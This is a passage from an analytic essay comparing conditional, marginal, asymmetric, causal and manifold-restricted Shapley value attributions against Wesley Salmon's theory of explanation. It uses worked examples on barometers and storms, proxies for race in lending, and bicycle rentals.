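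Another remedy, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, is to average only over orders that place causes before their effects. The barometer then gets zero, however many displays there are. Salmon's rule gives the same answer, but this remedy requires knowing that pressure drives the barometer. Kumar and colleagues regard the sensitivity to such prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Rozenfeld argues instead that people should welcome attempts to add causal information, even as assumptions, because a method without it relies on hidden assumptions. Rozenfeld's point seems stronger here, since the barometer's 0.172 already depends on giving equal weight to an order that wrongly places the barometer before pressure.

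### Hexed salt and the man on the pill

Conditional Shapley values partly preserve the greatest strength of Salmon's model, its exclusion of irrelevant factors. A feature gets exactly zero if the model doesn't use it and it is independent of all the other features taken together. Its value doesn't affect the output, and learning it doesn't change our expectations about the features the model does use, so it adds nothing to any coalition.

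Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, even if that feature is independent of each of the other features separately. For example, whether two fair coins match is independent of how either coin landed, but someone who knows that they match and that one landed heads also knows how the other landed. A "match" column could therefore get credit for the output of a model that uses only the two coins.

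Suppose we have 100 samples, 20 of table salt and 80 of sand, and a model that returns 1 for salt and 0 for sand. If a witch tosses a coin for each sample to decide whether to cast a dissolving spell on it, conditional Shapley values give the spell no credit. This improves on Hempel's deductive model, which accepted the spell as part of an explanation.

The result is different if she casts the spell only on salt, say on 10 of the 20 salt samples. The average output is 0.2, and it rises to 1 if we know that a sample is salt or if we know only that it is hexed. For a hexed sample, the two features therefore get 0.4 each, and the spell gets half the credit for the prediction that the salt will dissolve.

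Salmon's 1971 model avoids this because it requires every cell to be homogeneous, and the unhexed salt would share a cell with the sand. The attribution for a hexed sample is calculated without checking the unhexed cell. It uses the average for samples that share this sample's features, and none of the hexed samples are sand.

John Jones, who takes his wife's birth control pills, is a harder case, because a model that predicts pregnancy should use the pill. Suppose it returns 0 for men, 0.01 for women who take the pill and 0.5 for women who don't. Half the population are women, half the women take the pill, and Jones is the only man who does, in a population large enough that he doesn't affect the averages. The average output is 0.1275 and Jones's is 0. Conditional Shapley values attribute −0.069 to his being male and −0.059 to the pill, so the pill makes up nearly half of the explanation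 for why the model gives him no chance of becoming pregnant.

Salmon's rule would discard the pill, because it makes no difference once we know that Jones is male. It would keep being male, which still lowers the probability of pregnancy from 0.01 to 0 once we know that he takes the pill. Conditional Shapley values credit the pill because they average over orders, which includes a comparison that is relevant to women but not to Jones. If the reference class contains only men, every average is 0 and so is every credit. This correctly removes the pill, but being male also gets no credit.

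Here, a defender can also say that the credit reflects information. If a witch hexes only salt, the spell is a perfect sign that a sample is salt, and most people who take the pill are unlikely to become pregnant. This helps someone who wants to know which columns would let an outsider guess the model's output, for example when deciding what to keep private. But it doesn't explain why the model returned 1 for this sample, because the model would have returned 1 without the spell.

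### From the model's output to the event

Salmon's demand for homogeneous classes causes no trouble if we only want to explain a model's output. Salmon discussed, in reply to Coffa, the claim that only trivial classes are objectively homogeneous, and trivial classes are enough to explain the output of a deterministic model.

The problem returns if we take the attribution as an explanation of the storm itself. The model outputs 0.80 when the pressure drops, but we saw that if some drops are deep and others shallow, the barometer can carry information about storms that the recorded pressure doesn't. In that example, storms follow about 82 per cent of the drops that the barometer registers and 65 per cent of those it misses.

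None of this changes the attributions. The model is the same and the recorded features occur together as often as before, so the barometer still gets 0.172 and the pressure 0.388. Once we know the pressure, the barometer reading still doesn't change the model's output, although it now changes the probability of a storm. For the same reason, v(barometer) is 0.585, while storms now follow on about 0.596 of the days when the barometer falls.

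The credits can be read as facts about storms if the model returns the true probability of a storm for every combination of the listed features. In that case, v(S) is the true probability of a storm given the features in S, and each contribution measures statistical relevance to the storm in Salmon's sense. The original storm model meets this condition, but models trained on real data meet it only approximately. Similarly, Michiels and colleagues describe conditional values as true to both the data and the model, rather than just "true to the data", because a model's form may be too simple to capture some relations in the data.

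Salmon's own difficulty remains even when the condition is met. Suppose two loan applicants have identical features, but one defaults and the other repays. If the bank hasn't recorded what distinguished them, such as an illness or a lost job, the class they share is not homogeneous for default. The attribution then explains why people like them have a certain risk, but not why one of them defaulted.

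The uses that favour conditional values tend to concern the world as well as the model. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes them as better suited to explaining a whole system, where impossible combinations of features could cause problems, than to explaining the model alone. More of Salmon's demands apply when an explanation covers more than the model.

### Features that stand in for a protected trait

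The best argument for giving credit to unused features comes from cases of discrimination. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk et al., 2016) discusses redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes, which are closely linked to race in a segregated city. A test that only changed an applicant's race would not detect the discrimination, because the decision would stay the same.

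Their method assumes that if we can predict a feature from the others, the others still carry its information. To measure the influence of race, they change the other columns as little as possible until nobody could predict race from them. In a numerical column such as income, they take the people at the same rank within each racial group and replace their values with the median of the groups' values at that rank. They then run the same model on the altered data, without retraining it, and treat the loss of accuracy as the direct and indirect influence of race.

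In a test of the method on 6,000 invented items in two classes, one column held the item's row number, another held twice that number and a third held its negative, so all three contained the same information. A decision tree trained on the data used only one of them. Removing the information in any of the three cut the tree's accuracy from 100 per cent to between 50 and 53 per cent, while an earlier method gave influence only to the column the tree used. In census records for 48,842 people, which contain education twice, as a label and as a number, both versions received the same influence score.

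Kumar and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the audit method, note that the conditional value function fits the same principle. A column that helps to predict the features in use can get credit, which Adler and colleagues would consider a good thing. Changing the labels in the storm example shows why. Suppose a bank's model assigns a risk of 0.80 to the 200 of 1,000 applicants who live in one district and 0.10 to everyone else. Minority applicants make up 180 of the 200 and 80 of the other 800. The model doesn't use race, but for a minority applicant from the district, race gets a credit of 0.172. This number was a mistake in the weather example, but here it is a warning that the district is a proxy for race.

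The defence succeeds here because the question is about association. An auditor can find out whether the model's outputs depend on race in the actual population without knowing why the minority lives in that district, so underdetermination does little harm.

However, the barometer-style relevance alone, before any averaging, answers the auditor's question. The average risk is 0.585 for minority applicants and 0.119 for the others, which is enough to show the inequality. Averaging race's contribution with the zero it adds once we know the district only makes the effect look smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect this kind of bias, but concede that simpler methods such as correlation analysis can also identify stand-in variables.

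The averaging also lets a bank reduce the credit to race without changing the model or the applicants. If it lists the district twice, once by name and once by postcode, the credit falls from 0.172 to 0.115, and a third version reduces it to 0.086. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could produce different figures for this reason. Adler and colleagues' method doesn't divide a fixed total, so a duplicate column needn't lower the original's score.

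A feature can also get a credit of zero when it affects the model's output. Suppose that a model adds 10 points to an applicant's risk score for belonging to a minority and 40 points for heavy debts. Half of the applicants belong to the minority, and 30 per cent of them have heavy debts, compared with 70 per cent of the others. The average score is 22 for the minority, 28 for the others and 25 overall. A minority applicant with light debts scores 10. If we know nothing else about her, learning that she belongs to the minority lowers her expected score by 3 points, from 25 to 22. If we already know that her debts are light, it raises her expected score by 3 points, from 7 to 10. The two contributions cancel, so her minority status gets a credit of zero, even though it raised her score from 0 to 10.

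*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that when a stand-in for a protected trait and an innocent feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, a SHAP audit of one trained model flags the stand-in with a probability of about one half. One of its examples is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Two auditors who train the same kind of model on the same data may reach opposite conclusions because the training started from different random numbers. The paper proposes training many models and combining their attributions. This helps a regulator assess a bank's method of building models, but it is less relevant to a customer refused by one particular model, since two models trained from different starting points may actually rely on different features.

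*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audited several kinds of Shapley values with human analysts and found that conditional values significantly increased the analysts' confidence but did not make them more accurate. This doesn't show that the values were wrong, since a correct measure of information can mislead people who mistake it for a measure of what the model uses.

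## What changes when features are set instead of observed

A conditional Shapley value gives credit to the barometer because the pressure has usually dropped on days when the barometer falls. We can break this connection by setting the barometer reading ourselves, for example by pushing the needle. Marginal Shapley values use this idea by measuring how a model's output changes when we set some of its inputs and leave the others as they were.

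### The marginal value function

To find the marginal value of a group of features S, we keep the values that those features have in the input we are explaining. We then pick a record at random from the background data and copy all the other features from it, even if its values for the features in S are quite different. The value of S is the model's average output over many such mixtures:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

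Here x_S denotes the values we keep and X_R the remaining features. The remaining features all come from the same random record, so they stay correlated with each other, but they no longer depend statistically on the features in S.

On a day when the pressure drops and the barometer falls, the conditional and marginal value functions differ in only one place for the storm model:

| Features known or set | Conditional value | Marginal value |
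|---|---|---|
| none | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| pressure drops | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| barometer falls | 0.585 | 0.24 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If we set the barometer to "falls", we still draw the pressure from all 1,000 days, and it drops on only 200 of them. The average output is therefore 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.24, the same as if we had set nothing. The barometer adds nothing whether we set it first or second, so it gets zero and the pressure gets the whole 0.56. On days without a pressure drop, the pressure gets −0.14 and the barometer again gets zero.

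A feature that the model ignores always gets an attribution of zero, whatever it correlates with, because replacing its value never changes an output. Adding extra barometer displays therefore makes no difference. If the witch hexes only salt, being salt gets all the credit for the prediction that a sample will dissolve, and the spell gets none.

Marginal values can also show a feature's influence when conditional values do not. Under the loan model that adds 10 points for belonging to a minority and 40 for heavy debts, the minority applicant with light debts got a conditional credit of zero for her minority status. Her marginal credit for it is 5 points, because the model adds 10 points for her and an average of 5 across all applicants. Her light debts get −20, and the two credits together account for the difference between the average score of 25 and her score of 10.

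### Treating a model's inputs as causes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal values are the right ones for explaining a model. They distinguished the true features of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the program, which are normally the same but can differ. For example, atmospheric pressure drives a barometer's reading, but the program takes the pressure and the reading as separate entries, so changing one leaves the other as it was.

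Janzing and colleagues used notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y over the cases where we observe X = x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y if we set X to x. When we set some of a program's inputs, the rest keep their usual distribution, so the average with "do" is exactly the marginal value. The only causal assumption in this derivation is that the inputs cause the output, so it holds however the true features affect each other.

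Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee should not have defined SHAP with conditional averages, and that the shortcut they used, assuming independent features, is correct. Janzing and colleagues wanted to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

The main example has two features that always have the same value, like air pressure and the reading of a barometer that never fails. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. If both are 1, the output is 0.5 above the average. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25, while marginal values give 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. Salmon's screening-off rule can't choose between two such features, but an analyst can tell which one the model uses by entering 1 for one and 0 for the other, a combination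 that never occurs in the data.

Salmon used the same strategy when he asked the theatre managers to cancel performances at random. He faced two difficulties that an analyst with a computer model doesn't. The managers had to cancel in a way that had no other connection with the actors' health, and Salmon needed a reason to think the result also held for ordinary evenings. An analyst who types in a barometer reading knows that this doesn't change the pressure entry. The program also computes the same function whether its inputs come from a weather station or from the analyst, so it would give the same output for those inputs on an ordinary day.

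Janzing and colleagues stress, though, that the effect in this experiment is the program's output, not anything in the outside world. Marginal credits would therefore be the same for a model that predicted storms from the barometer because its training data contained no pressure readings. The barometer would get all the credit, which would be correct about the model but misleading about the weather.

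### Inputs that never occur

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, by Aas, Jullum and Løland (also in 2019), took the opposite side. It accepted Lundberg and Lee's definition but objected to Kernel SHAP's shortcut of treating features as independent, because in real data they very rarely are. The paper developed several ways to estimate the conditional averages and compared them with Kernel SHAP. In a simulation with a linear model and three equally correlated features, all the new methods did better than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a simulation with ten features and skewed data, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the best new method.

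These errors measure the distance from the conditional values, which Aas and colleagues treated as the truth. Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations and found that marginal values were more accurate. But they used linear models and took a feature's true credit to be its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, which is the marginal value in a linear model. Each group therefore measured accuracy against its own definition, so neither set of simulations shows which definition to prefer.

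A banking example from Aas and colleagues at least shows that the choice matters. They trained a model on 12,696 customers to predict mortgage default from 28 features of account transactions. For one customer, the group of related features that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

A stronger objection to marginal values is that they depend on inputs that never occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with images of handwritten digits, where the calculation combines some pixels from one digit with the rest from another. These mixtures lie outside the data manifold, the region that real inputs occupy. The model was not trained on such inputs, so it may respond to them arbitrarily, and the marginal value includes these responses in its average.

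To test how much harm this does, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records of 20 numbers each. In an ordinary record, all 20 numbers are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In one record in a hundred, the first five are readings of the opposite value. They fitted a model that identified these outliers perfectly, so the first five numbers should get the five largest credits. Marginal values failed to give this result for a quarter of the outliers when noise was lowest and two thirds when it was highest. Conditional values failed far less often.

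Marginal values failed because the calculation combined records of zeros with records of ones, which creates outliers by breaking the same pattern that real outliers break. This test is better than the ones that assume a definition, because the way the data were generated determines the right answer. It is also an unusually hard case for marginal values, since the model's only task is to detect combinations that don't belong together. Mixed records cause no problem for the storm model, which uses only one column and returns a sensible number for each of its values.

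Frye and colleagues also argued that a model can stay biased while its marginal credits hide the bias. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They then trained it further, with a penalty for depending on sex, until the marginal credit for sex fell to zero. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, and their conditional credits were nearly the same.

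A defender of marginal values can reply that the credit of zero was correct, because the second network no longer used the sex column directly and reached nearly the same predictions through columns correlated with sex. This is the proxy problem from the last section, and an auditor can find it by comparing average predictions for men and women. But an adversary can also make marginal values misrepresent how the model treats real people. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier research that showed how to build a classifier that relies entirely on race for real inputs but behaves differently on artificial mixtures. Most of the marginal calculation uses these mixtures, so race can get zero credit even though it decides every real case.

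### Keeping the inputs realistic

Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2019 paper with Janzing, proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. As with marginal values, we set the features in S and draw the others independently of them. We then discard every mixture that falls outside a chosen region Z, such as the part of the input space where most real data lie:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

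The aim is to keep the causal meaning of setting a feature while ignoring how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. An owner who changes the model only outside Z can't change the attribution.

In one test, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned the first and ignored the second. They counted how often the second feature got the larger credit across 500 inputs. This never happened with unrestricted interventional values, but it happened for 4 per cent of the inputs with ManifoldShap and for more than 30 per cent with conditional values. They then altered the model so that the second feature affected the output, but only outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. The second feature then got the larger credit for more than half of the inputs with unrestricted interventional values, and for about 10 per cent with ManifoldShap.

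They also tested an adversarial classifier on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. It used only race when an input was realistic, and otherwise used two invented columns that they had correlated with race. Marginal and conditional values both ranked one of the invented columns first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first.

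The 4 per cent of errors on the unaltered model show the drawback of the compromise. Once we discard unrealistic mixtures, setting one feature again restricts the values that the others can take, so the correlation returns. Suppose that in the storm example we choose a region that contains only the two most common combinations, which cover 90 per cent of the days. In both, the barometer and the pressure agree. If we set the barometer to "falls", the only mixtures left have a pressure drop, so the average output is 0.80. The barometer and the pressure then get 0.28 each. The barometer therefore gets more than its conditional credit of 0.172, even though the model doesn't use it.

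If the region contains all four combinations, the barometer's attribution is zero. The explanation therefore depends on how rare an input has to be before we ignore it. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and let the analyst adjust the region. But with a perfect barometer, the only realistic inputs are those where the two features agree, so ManifoldShap gives the same attributions as conditional Shapley values, and adjusting the region doesn't help.

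### The applicant and the biologist

Chen and colleagues' experiment with leukaemia genes favoured conditional values, but marginal values did better in their second experiment. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults using records from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals, and imagined that applicants with a high predicted risk wanted to know how to lower it. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value in the data. A better explanation should make the predicted risk fall faster, and it fell far more when they used the ranking by marginal values.

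As the paper itself points out, conditional values spread credit to features that the model barely uses, and changing those features does little. In a logistic regression, a feature's marginal credit, measured in log odds, is exactly the change from replacing the feature with its average. The test therefore measured the quantity that marginal values calculate, so it would have been surprising if they had done worse than conditional values. It is still a fair test of usefulness if the applicant wants to know which entries on the form raised the score.

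Marginal Shapley values are less useful as a guide to what the applicant should do, because they leave out the connections between features by design. Someone who closes bank accounts to improve one entry on the form may also change others, because the entries reflect connected circumstances. The features also included age, which nobody can set to the average.

In the leukaemia experiment, the researchers cared little about the particular model. Many models can fit the same measurements equally well, and a biologist wants to find the genes that affect the drug response, regardless of which ones a given model uses. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit most uses of explainable AI, where people want to understand the model itself, while conditional values are "true to the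 data" and can suit scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues would prefer to avoid the choice by rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which both methods agree.

Most of this debate dates from 2019 and 2020, and recent work has not ended it. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist for researchers, which includes the choice of value function. This is sensible advice for a research paper, but it doesn't help the applicant, who will probably read "because of your postcode" as a claim about what the bank's program did with the postcode.

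### Adding causes in the world

Marginal values give a remote cause no credit if it affects the output only through another feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. If an autumn day and a winter day are both 13 degrees, marginal values explain the two predictions identically, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

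Suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree, and the yearly average temperature is 12 degrees, with averages of 15 in autumn and 4 in winter. On both days the prediction is 100 above the average, and marginal values attribute all of that to temperature. If we add the season first, the winter day gets −800 for the season and +900 for unusually warm weather, while the autumn day gets +300 for the season and −200 for cool weather. Many people would find the attribution that includes the season a better explanation of why a given number of customers is likely to come.

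Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, developed this approach of adding causes before their effects. They dropped Shapley's symmetry axiom, kept the others, and averaged only over orders that respect known causal relations. They also kept the conditional value function, because drawing features independently from census data would produce people who have never married and are also husbands. An analyst who wants to emphasise immediate causes can add effects first instead.

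Their method doesn't need a complete causal graph. In a test with census data, they required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. With ordinary conditional Shapley values, sex had a fairly small share of the credit for the income model's accuracy. With the required ordering, it had the largest share, because sex helps predict later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

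Heskes and colleagues changed the value function instead. They applied Pearl's "do" to the features in the world, not just to the model's inputs. If we set the season to winter, the temperature falls, and the model's average prediction falls with it. If we set the barometer's reading, the pressure doesn't change. They averaged over all feature orders, although their value function can also be combined with restricted orders.

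The storm and the school rash show what these methods achieve. The numbers in the table are the credits to the barometer and to the seat next to an infected classmate, which the models ignore:

| Method | Causal knowledge it requires | Barometer | Seat, infection caught in class | Seat, infection caught on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditional | none | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| marginal | that the inputs cause the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
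| asymmetric | which features come before which | 0 | 0.345 | 0.172 |
| causal | the order, and which features share an unrecorded cause | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

Of the Shapley values compared here, only the causal ones credit the seat exactly when it causes the infection. Heskes and colleagues note that asymmetric values don't distinguish a hidden common cause from a pair of features that influence each other. Both cases count as ties in the causal ordering, and conditional averaging then gives credit for the correlation.

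Asymmetric values can also change when an analyst declares a causal order between features that have no effect on each other. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. When it returns 1 and no order is declared, each coin gets a credit of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, the first coin's credit drops to 0 and the second's rises to ½.

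Causal knowledge has to come from outside the calculation. In the software package *shapr* (2025), asymmetric values require the user to supply an order, in which groups of features can tie. Causal values also require the user to say which groups are subject to confounding by an unrecorded common cause. If a user wrongly declares that the barometer drives the pressure, the barometer gets 0.172 under causal Shapley values and 0.345 under asymmetric ones. The program can't detect the mistake, because the records look the same either way.

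*Shapley Flow* (2020) divides the credit among the arrows of a causal graph rather than among the features. In the classroom version of the rash, one arrow would run from the seat to the infection and another from the infection to the model's output. In an example with income data, age seemed unimportant under marginal, conditional and asymmetric values, but *Shapley Flow* showed that it affected the prediction in opposite directions along different arrows. This is the most informative of these methods, but it also requires the most causal knowledge, because the analyst has to draw the graph. According to Frye, Rowat and Feige, such knowledge is extremely rare in machine learning, where a data set may have hundreds or thousands of features.

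### How the methods fare as explanations

Marginal Shapley values fit Woodward's interventionism well. Setting one feature changes the model's output only through that feature, and the analyst can choose its value without regard to the others. Setting a feature therefore meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention. If a feature's marginal Shapley value is nonzero, some change to that feature would change the output for some input.

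A nonzero marginal value does not guarantee that the feature made a difference in this case, as John Jones and his wife's birth control pills show. The pregnancy model's average output is 0.1275, and its output for Jones is 0. If we set only the pill, we draw the sex at random and the average output is 0.005, half of the 0.01 that the model returns for women who take the pill. The marginal values are therefore −0.066 for being male and −0.061 for the pill. The pill's share is slightly larger than it was with conditional values.

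An interventionist wouldn't say the pill explains Jones's result, because if we change his pill entry to "no" and leave him male, the output is still 0. The pill's credit comes from comparisons in which we haven't yet fixed his sex, so it reflects what the pill does for women. Setting features instead of observing them removes the credit given to the barometer, which the model ignores, but not the credit given to the pill, which the model uses for other people. Kumar and colleagues' complaint about averaging answers to different questions therefore applies to marginal values too. The better interventionist explanation for Jones is the single comparison between his output with and without the pill, which anyone with access to the model can make.

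Causal Shapley values also fit interventionism, but they concern interventions on the world rather than on the model's inputs. With them, a patient with a high heart rate could learn what the model would predict, on average, if obesity changed, provided that the causal assumptions are right. The patient may care more about that than about what the model would predict if a clerk changed one box on the form.

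Salmon's later account explains an event by the processes and interactions that lead to it and make it up. None of these methods provides that, because they all run the model on various inputs and record the outputs without examining what happens in between. Suppose one program stores the storm probabilities in a table and another calculates the same numbers with a large neural network. If the two agree on every possible input, all of the methods give them identical credits, even though the processes and interactions inside them differ greatly.

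Tracing a network's computations wouldn't be enough either. A complete record of its multiplications would include those that made no difference to the result, which is the problem Hitchcock illustrated with the blue spot on the cue ball. A marginal Shapley value supplies some of the relevance that Salmon's final position also required, though averaged over many comparisons. Identifying the causal process would require studying the network's internal workings.

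If the aim is to explain the world, conditional Shapley values can serve as evidence in the first stage of Salmon's two-stage account. Frye and colleagues' work on the data manifold supports this. They trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and calculated each drug's conditional Shapley value for the model's accuracy. They then trained 1,024 separate models, one for every subset of the ten drugs, and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional values from the single model. Conditional values thus indicate which drugs carry information about LSD use, and a researcher could then ask why.

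Salmon's first stage, gathering statistical relevance relations, makes much less sense for explaining a program. Salmon needed statistics as evidence because nobody can hold the atmosphere still and move the barometer. Changing a program's input takes a fraction of a second, whereas conditional averages are slow and difficult to estimate. An analyst who wants to know whether a model uses a column can find out more easily by changing the column and checking whether the output changes.

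### Whether a program needs a causal explanation

One could reject this whole comparison because Salmon's standards were for explaining nature, and a trained model is an artefact. Its owner can inspect every weight, and its output follows deductively from the weights and the input, so there is no hidden cause to discover. The explanation people need depends on what they want to do. The convict and the patient in the examples from Michiels and colleagues need different explanations, and neither is more correct. Salmon himself didn't expect his theory to hold everywhere.

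This argument succeeds against some of Salmon's demands. Nobody needs an objectively homogeneous class to explain the output of a deterministic function, and a customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan rarely needs a description of the computer's processor. The argument also explains why an auditor can reasonably use conditional Shapley values to look for proxies, as long as the auditor treats the values as measures of association.

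Statistical relevance isn't enough to explain a program's output. A program's inputs cause its output in the ordinary sense, so "the score is high because of her postcode" is a causal claim about the program, and we can test it. If the program doesn't use postcodes, the claim is false, however well her postcode predicts her score. Salmon's reason for rejecting the barometer as an explanation of storms applies here without any theory of causal processes, and it applies more strongly than it did to storms because there is no doubt about which features the program uses.

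Frye and colleagues give a deeper reply in their work on the data manifold. They argue that if two models give the same output for every input that can occur, the models share the same biases and their formulas are a misleading guide. Suppose one model predicts storms from the pressure and another from a perfect barometer. The models agree on every day, so conditional values explain both in the same way, crediting each feature with 0.28. Marginal values credit 0.56 to the pressure in the first model and 0.56 to the barometer in the second.

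Whether this difference matters depends on how sure we are that the barometer will always match the pressure. If it can't do otherwise, the two models will never behave differently, and there is little reason to insist that only one of them uses the barometer. But real barometers fail, and when the needle sticks, the first model will still predict the storm and the second won't. We could have learned from the marginal credits which one to trust.
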